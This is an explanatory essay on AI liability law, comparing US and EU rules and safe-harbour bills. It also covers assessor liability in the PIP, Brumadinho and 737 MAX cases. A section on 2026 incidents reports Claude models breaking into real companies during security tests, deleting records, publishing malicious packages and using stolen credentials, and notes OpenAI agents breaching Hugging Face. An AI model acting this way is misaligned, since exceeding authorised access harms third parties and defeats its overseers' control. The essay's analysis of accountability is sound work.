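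Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. The commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant to take up an earlier proposal, and that the AI Act and the product liability directive already covered parts of the problem. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The centre-right is divided, however, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection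 system that would include liability requirements.

Síkela's answer works well for individuals injured by a product on sale, but recent incidents have involved other kinds of victim. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A company cannot claim under the product liability directive. Even an individual's claim could fail if the developer proved that it had neither put the model on the market nor into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says such incidents have led several members to see gaps in the law.

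Reviving the withdrawn 2022 proposal would not give its supporters everything they want. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes. That manufacturer is liable without proof of fault, but the proposal dealt only with claims in which the claimant has to show fault. The product liability directive already makes software manufacturers liable on the same basis as the charger's maker. The law van Sparrentak wants would also cover testing and development, and would have to be new.

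### One missed stroke under both sets of rules

An invented case shows how each system treats the same record. A company develops a tool that sorts brain scans by urgency and requires it to detect at least 92% of strokes. In testing, it detects 940 of 1,000 strokes. The FDA clears it through 510(k), a European notified body certifies it as a medical device, and the company starts selling it in early 2027.

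The test set included 40 strokes in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps control balance. The tool found only 22, or 55%. A test engineer reported this before the launch. A manager closed the report with a note that the tool had met its overall requirement, and nobody told the hospitals. A few months later, a 38-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with severe dizziness. The tool ranks her scan as routine, a radiologist reads it six hours later, and she never walks unaided again.

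If she is in the United States, she can sue the company for negligence. The company shows that it followed its process and exceeded its requirement. Her lawyers obtain the engineer's report through *discovery*, which requires each side to hand over relevant evidence. They can then apply Judge Hand's formula. If the tool checks scans from 200 patients a year with this kind of stroke, it will miss about 90. If one miss in ten causes a lasting injury worth $1 million, the expected loss is $9 million a year. Telling hospitals to read dizzy patients' scans immediately might cost $200,000. The company's 94% detection rate is still evidence of care, but it isn't a reason for failing to send the warning.

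She can also claim that the product was defective because it lacked this warning. A design claim is harder, since she would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, perhaps a model trained on more scans of the cerebellum. Under *Lohr*, the 510(k) clearance blocks neither claim. If the tool had gone through premarket approval, *Riegel* would block both unless the company had broken a matching federal requirement. She must still prove that earlier treatment would probably have spared her the injury. If she wins, the manager's note could support punitive damages, because it suggests the company knew of a danger and ignored it.

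If she is in Germany, she does not have to prove that the company was careless. The hospital's log and a scan that shows the stroke should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the company refuses to disclose its test results, the court presumes that the tool was defective. If it complies, it hands over the engineer's report. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, so the report may show that the company breached a mandatory safety requirement. That breach would also lead the court to presume a defect.

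Without that report her case would be weaker. One missed stroke does not prove a defect, since nobody can expect the tool to detect every stroke. If the court does find a defect, it can presume causation, because brain damage after late treatment is the kind of harm that a tool that misses strokes typically causes. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that she reached the hospital too late for treatment to work.

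The company's other defences are weak. It cannot argue that legal requirements caused the defect, because none made the tool miss strokes in the cerebellum. Nor can it argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because its own engineer discovered it. It may still blame the radiologist, but under the directive another party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. The company would have to pay her in full and then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed compensation only for its own share of the fault.

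### What the developer did with the warning

The record would help the company much more if the manager had accepted the engineer's finding, ordered more tests, and instructed hospitals to read dizzy patients' scans immediately, but the woman's hospital had ignored the instruction. An American jury would see that the company had found a risk and responded to it, so the negligence and warning claims would probably fail. A German court would count the instruction in the company's favour when deciding whether the tool was defective, but that might not be enough. The patient would never have seen the instruction, and the court could decide that people are entitled to expect a stroke tool to do better than 55%.

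The company could also have avoided the damaging report by never examining cerebellar strokes separately. In the US this can work in practice. Failing to test for a foreseeable weakness may itself be negligent, but the patient would need her own experts to find the weakness and show that the company should have looked for it. Not testing protects the company less under the directive, because the state-of-the-art defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time.

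Fear of creating evidence can discourage the honest record-keeping that assurance depends on. Reed Smith advises companies to protect confidential legal analysis and warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A cautious company may respond by asking its engineers to write less down.

Under US evidence law, lawyers cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier version was defective, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. Under the directive, by contrast, courts must consider any recall or other safety intervention. Neither system gives comparable protection to an engineer's report written before the accident. A developer that records a problem and fixes it has a good, though not guaranteed, defence to a US negligence claim, but may still have to pay damages in Europe.

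## Laws that would protect developers who pass assurance

Passing an assessment gives a developer useful evidence in court, but the developer can still lose. Some legislators have proposed *safe harbours*, which would reduce liability for injuries caused by an AI system if the developer followed a recognised process. The strongest kind is immunity, which ends a claim even if the claimant could prove that the developer was careless. A *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care lets the claim go ahead but requires the claimant to produce enough evidence to overcome it. This protects developers less than it seems to, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The weakest kind only requires the court to consider the assessment.

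### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

One Californian bill went through all of these forms in 18 months. State senator Jerry McNerney's first version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. In return, developers would receive civil immunity for harms caused by a certified system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 version. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The standards would be voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and a developer that failed to meet them could lose its certificate.

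By May 2025, California's SB 813 offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 does not include even that protection (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires a state agency to develop, by the start of 2028, criteria for designating expert assessors ("independent verification organizations") and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire an assessor, and an assessor may accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result.

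If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". American courts already treat evidence of compliance in much the same way. In practice, the law may mainly make it harder for a judge to keep the audit from the jury, as the judge in *Cisson* did with the surgical mesh's FDA clearance. Failure to meet one of the law's standards is also not enough by itself to establish liability.

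### A Texas defence that applies only to state penalties

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to IAPP, does not protect companies merely for following the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Act forbids people to develop or deploy AI with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A company that has broken one of these rules escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. It can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through testing or a complaint, and in those cases it need not follow any framework.

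Nobody checks the company's compliance in advance. If the attorney general alleges a violation, the company has 60 days to correct it before the state can sue.

The defence applies only when the state sues for penalties. These can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, with separate daily penalties for one that continues. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue. A Texan harmed by a stroke-detection tool would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and the defence would not apply to those claims. The developer could still offer its compliance with the NIST framework as evidence that it took care.

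### Immunity without an outside check

Two other bills would have gone much further, without requiring any assessor to examine the developer's work. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It concerns AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if it had done the following:

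- published a *model card*, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
- published the *model specification*, meaning the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- given professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the system to fail. It would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline and the delay caused an injury, or if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. The immunity would not cover fraud claims.

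*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents the bill as a way to create predictable standards, not "blanket immunity". Professionals would still have a duty to verify the system's outputs. But the bill's definition of an error includes output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so it would protect developers against many ordinary negligence claims.

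The developer of the stroke tool that missed 45% of strokes in the cerebellum knew about the weakness and told no hospital, so it would not qualify for immunity under the bill. If it had disclosed the weakness, it would be immune, and the patient could sue only the radiologist or the hospital. That might be fair, since they would have known when not to trust the tool. But if the developer had never tested cerebellar strokes separately, it would have had no known weakness to disclose and could keep its immunity unless its testing was reckless or less rigorous than that of its peers, which is the standard the bill sets for model cards. Judge Hand rejected the use of peers' practice as the standard of care in *The T. J. Hooper*.

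AIP's tracking page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Senator Bill Cunningham proposed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on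 the results.

The protocol has to state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by stating that it will use none. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's code-of-practice requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal route would at least involve an outside examiner. A developer would not need new documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

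OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death (Fortune, 2026). Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The state senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back on 22 May 2026 to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*). Illinois later enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large developers.

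| Measure | What the developer must do | Who checks | Protection | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law (in force) | Discover its own violation, and follow a recognised framework if it relies on internal review | Nobody in advance; a court if the state sues | No state penalty | Failing to discover the violation in a way the law lists |
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Obtain and keep a certificate | A private body designated by the attorney general | Immunity for harms from the certified system | Losing the certificate |
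| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing, as the audit is optional | An assessor, if the developer hires one | The audit counts as relevant evidence | Not applicable |
| RISE Act (stalled) | Publish a model card and specification, document known limits and keep all of them current | Nobody | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes the harm |
| SB 3444 (stalled) | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a report | Nobody, unless it chooses the federal route | Immunity for critical harms | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |

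As of December 2026, then, none of these measures lets a developer defeat an injured person's claim by passing an assessment.

### Published frameworks with no protection attached

California and New York have also enacted laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks but do not reduce their liability in return. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both apply mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

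*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The New York State Senate (2026) used the same words in its bill to amend the RAISE Act, and added that the Act creates no private right to sue. Under the New York bill, a developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

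An injured person therefore has the same claims as before and can also quote the developer's published framework. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a claimant could argue that departing from one violated a safety statute and was therefore negligent in itself. No court has settled whether this argument works, and it would probably apply only to the kinds of disasters the law addresses.

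This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little, because a company with a vague framework is less likely to break it than one with precise commitments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that a 2025 draft of SB 53 did not prescribe "any particular standards" for developers' plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

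### The case for protection

Supporters of safe harbours want developers to know in advance what the law expects of them. According to the RISE Act's findings, uncertainty about liability hinders the use of AI in professional services. Because a developer cannot predict what a jury will decide, a hospital might go without a tool that would catch more strokes than its radiologists do.

A safe harbour also gives developers a reason to have their systems assessed. If assessment is voluntary and brings no legal benefit, a cautious company may skip it to avoid the cost and the risk of creating damaging records.

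The other main argument is that a specialist body is better placed than courts to set the standards. Courts see one accident at a time, often years later, while a specialist body can study many systems and revise its rules as the technology changes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to join. In exchange, the developers would gain protection from claims over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection is narrower than the immunity in the first version of SB 813, because a developer would still answer for many of its own failures.

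### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers to face more liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, however careful they had been, which would give them a reason to look for precautions that aren't in any standard.

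Judge Hand's formula can be adapted to show how protection weakens that reason. Let *q* be the probability that injured people can overcome the developer's legal protection and win. If the developer considers only what it expects to pay, it will take a precaution when

B < q × P × L

where B is still the cost of the precaution and P × L the expected loss. Suppose that retraining the stroke tool would cost $2 million and prevent $9 million in expected losses. If patients win half the time, the developer expects to save $4.5 million, so it retrains the tool. If a strong presumption reduces their chances to one in ten, it expects to save only $900,000 and leaves the tool as it is. With full immunity it saves nothing. Companies also care about their reputations and their customers, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the patients would still have been better off with the retrained tool.

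Safe harbours also leave some victims without compensation. Under the RISE Act a patient could at least sue a careless doctor. Under SB 3444 the victims of a disaster might have nobody to sue who could compensate them, because the person who used the model to build a weapon is unlikely to be able to pay a billion dollars in damages. American law protects the makers of certain vaccines from many claims, but it also provides a fund that compensates injured people regardless of fault. None of the AI measures includes such a fund.

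Standards can also become outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort. A certificate based on last year's tests may not cover a danger that researchers discovered last month. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline partly addresses this problem, but it applies only to failures that the developer has discovered.

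Strict liability may lead a developer to withhold a tool that would save more people than it harms, because the developer pays for every injury but captures only part of the benefit. A developer also cannot pay for a disaster whose damages exceed its assets and insurance. To address this, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that show the developer was risking a much larger one.

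Encouraging assessments is the weakest reason for immunity, because Illinois has shown that a state can simply require them. The argument for expert standards is better, but it supports treating an assessment as evidence more than it supports letting it end a claim. SB 3444 is the hardest bill to justify, because it would give developers very strong protection from liability for the largest harms in return for a document that they write themselves and nobody has to check.

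### The 2026 Claude test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, and that the prompts stated there was no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

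Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

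If the security firm sued Anthropic, none of the four measures would block its claim. The Texas defence concerns state penalties, and SB 813 would at most let Anthropic offer an audit as evidence. The RISE Act would not apply because no professional was using the model to serve a client, nor would SB 3444, because the loss was too small. If the malicious package had caused a billion dollars of damage, the damage could have counted as a critical harm under SB 3444. The victims would then have had to prove that Anthropic itself had been reckless, which is harder than showing that its model had behaved recklessly. A court would also have had to decide how the bill's conditions, which refer to a model's release, apply to a test.

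The firm's negligence claim could draw on Anthropic's acknowledgment that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Those precautions seem a small burden compared with the risk of letting an unrestricted hacking model onto the internet.

SB 53 would have added little, because the topics it lists concern catastrophic risks and the security of the model itself. A framework can address all of them without explaining how a contractor should seal a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's containment and monitoring work also missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company now asks outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the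 model as it runs.

California's duty to report incidents has a similarly high threshold. A state emergency official told an August hearing that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Claude incidents probably did not meet it either, since Anthropic reported no injuries and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

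Anthropic therefore gave its account voluntarily. It notified Irregular and the three organisations then known to be affected. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledged that many factors had contributed, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Explaining its conduct in this way meets one part of accountability, but not the part that involves bearing consequences.

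In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, further analysis had led it to conclude that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. An outside check is worthwhile because a developer's candid account of its own failure can still be wrong.

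A state safe harbour could not stop a federal investigation, such as one by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a published safety framework could become evidence of what a company led the public to expect.

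### What Congress is considering

Proposals in Congress have since moved towards more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for those who make and use advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

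Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Whether such a law also blocked ordinary injury claims would depend on its wording, as in *Lohr* and *Riegel*.

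*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent, reports that a presidential task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. This would reward developers for disclosing failures rather than for passing an assessment, so it might make them less afraid of creating evidence that could be used against them. The limit would apply only to regulators' actions, and people harmed in an incident could still sue.

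## When the assessor or regulator has to answer

Most of these laws and proposals concern the developer. An injured person may also want to sue whoever checked the developer's work, especially if the developer has gone bankrupt. Such a claim is difficult because the assessor usually promised very little, and made those promises to someone other than the injured person.

### What an assessor promises, and to whom

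A certifier normally has a contract only with the company it examines. It agrees to check specific things, such as a quality management system, against a specific standard and with reasonable skill. It does not guarantee that the product is safe. The contract often caps what the certifier would owe its client and may say that nobody else can rely on the report. An injured third party never agreed to those terms but usually cannot enforce the contract either, so they have to show that the certifier owed them a separate duty in tort, the part of civil law that includes negligence.

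Courts have been wary of such duties when the loss is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that auditors had carelessly certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because allowing it would expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Physical injury makes a duty of care more likely, as two English cases show. In 1986 a surveyor for a classification society let a cracked cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, sail on after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are fit to sail. The House of Lords held in 1995 that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because liability might make such societies defensive. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified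 a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured in it. Many American courts similarly hold that someone who carelessly carries out a safety check for a client can be liable to others for physical harm if, for example, the check increased the danger or people relied on it.

### PIP: a certifier that did not compare two numbers

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million silicone breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. EU law required PIP to use a notified body, and it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the implants' design in 2004. From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, so staff could switch production back to the approved gel and hide the evidence. Le Quotidien du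 Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 inspections without finding a breach.

French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. A court later convicted its founder of fraud, including fraud against TÜV Rheinland. The estimated 400,000 women with PIP implants could expect little compensation from the company, so many sued TÜV Rheinland as the certifier.

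One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000 and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body has to do. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device. It left each country to decide under its own law when a careless notified body must compensate them.

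Schmitt lost, because the German courts had found no breach of duty in her case. A health insurer then tried to recover €50,287 that it had spent on operations for 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, rejected the insurer's argument that the certification contract protected patients. PIP had bought certification to get its product onto the market, and there was no sign that the women had chosen their implants because they were certified.

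The insurer could still sue in tort. The judges reasoned that in this field a notified body takes the place of a public authority, and that a German authority that carelessly approved a medicine could have to pay, at least as a last resort. They also reasoned that a certifier liable only to its client would risk a claim for being too strict but not for being too lax. The court sent the case back to Nuremberg to establish whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties.

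French courts took ten years to settle that point. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and the company paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it two years later, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold the company liable. It ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported.

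The decisive evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP deleted the entries for unapproved gel but left those for approved gel accurate. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the remaining entries showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors acknowledged having checked the purchasing department. TÜV Rheinland argued that reconciling purchases with production was complex and required only if something else had raised suspicion. The judges disagreed, finding that the mismatch was itself grounds for suspicion and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

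In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) also upheld a finding of fault against TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which had supplied the auditors. The auditors had played down the deviations they found and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP and handled the setting of the certifier's fee. French law made it easier for the women to sue because someone outside a contract who is harmed by its breach can rely on that breach in a tort claim.

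The French and German judges disagreed about the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The Bundesgerichtshof considered it a condition for selling the implants, not a seal of quality that patients could place special trust in. The Cour de cassation accepted that the mark inspires confidence even among women outside the EU, and allowed those women to claim too. The German view is closer to what a certificate establishes, though people probably read one more as the French court did.

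The 2023 rulings made the finding of fault final but left open how much TÜV Rheinland owes. The Aix court had held it responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had held it responsible only from September 2006, although the records were suspicious by 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates and sent the open questions to an appeal court in Lyon. It upheld provisional payments of €3,000 for anxiety and €3,000 for the moral harm of discovering the fraud. In two 2024 rulings it again accepted that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

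### Brumadinho: a dam with a stability certificate

On 25 January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The dam held waste from an iron ore mine. Brazilian rules required regular declarations that such dams were stable. The local subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had signed two of these declarations for the dam in 2018.

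Engineers express a dam's stability as a *factor of safety*, its strength divided by the load on it. At 1 the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the danger that the wet waste would suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. An engineer warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably not pass, and later told police that a Vale manager had pressed him to sign. Prosecutors allege that Vale had already replaced another consultancy that was unwilling to declare the dam stable. Unlike PIP's certifier, which was deceived, TÜV SÜD had the low figure in its own calculations.

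Police arrested two of the TÜV SÜD engineers within days, though a court soon released them. In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. A dispute over which court should hear the case took three years, and the case restarted in the federal courts in January 2023. The federal court scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, after which a judge has to decide whether to send the homicide charges to a jury. On that timetable, any verdict will come more than eight years after the collapse.

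In 2021, Vale agreed to a settlement of about $7 billion with the Brazilian authorities. Victims' relatives and the town of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where a court held a first hearing in September 2021. Those claims had produced no final judgment by the start of 2026. TÜV SÜD denies liability and says the declarations complied with Brazilian rules.

### The 737 MAX: a manufacturer that checked itself for the regulator

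Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements depended on assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. Under *Organization Designation Authorization*, a manufacturer's employees examine designs and approve documents on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of around 45 oversaw them. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire, but these employees depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

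Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn how much more powerful it had become. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly within seconds. Boeing had simulated the tail movement without the faulty sensor reading and the other warnings that came with it. According to a 2020 House committee report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had found the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency.

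In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by concealing information about MCAS. They agreed to defer the case in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, with $500 million for the victims' families. In 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Boeing then promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, despite his misgivings. Families of the victims challenged the dismissal.

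No FAA official faced criminal charges. The only person charged was Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, whom prosecutors accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million to settle a civil case alleging that he had misled investors. Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of those who died in the second crash.

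### Why public regulators rarely pay

The US government can be sued only where it has agreed to be, and it has not agreed to suits over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families and an airline sued the government after a fire on a Boeing 707 killed 123 people. They argued that the FAA had certified the aircraft without checking whether its lavatory waste bin could contain a fire. The Supreme Court dismissed the claims. The FAA had chosen to inspect only samples of manufacturers' work, and the Court was unwilling to decide for the agency how to use a limited number of inspectors.

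The protection does not cover officials who ignore a specific legal instruction, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that regulators had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The court let the case proceed. A regulator is therefore safer from lawsuits with a general duty to oversee than with a checklist. Legislators face a tradeoff, because precise duties make a regulator easier to hold to account but also easier to sue.

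There are good reasons for the protection. Taxpayers would fund any damages, and a regulator that feared lawsuits might refuse to approve useful products, since patients who never receive a treatment seldom sue. Regulators are also accountable in other ways. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress held public hearings and passed a law that requires the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf. These measures can expose a failure and change the rules, but they do not compensate the people harmed.

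### AI assessors have few rules to break

Private AI assessors are closer to TÜV Rheinland than to the FAA, because they work for a fee and have no sovereign immunity. Demand for them is about to grow. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. California's SB 813 leaves audits optional.

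Requiring developers to hire an auditor does not by itself give injured people a claim against the auditor. Unless legislation settles the matter, they will have to argue, as the PIP patients did, that the audit exists to protect them. They will also have to show what a competent auditor would have done, which is difficult in a new field. Kim and colleagues interviewed specialists for their 2026 design for third-party assurance and found that existing standards were mostly internal, improvised and specific to each use.

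Their design offers a starting point for a professional standard. The assessor holds interviews, collects the data, code, models and documents, and grades the development process and its results separately. The final report gives one of four ratings, adapted from financial auditing. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. That rating is useful because an assessor who lacks evidence can say so instead of passing the system or quietly losing the client.

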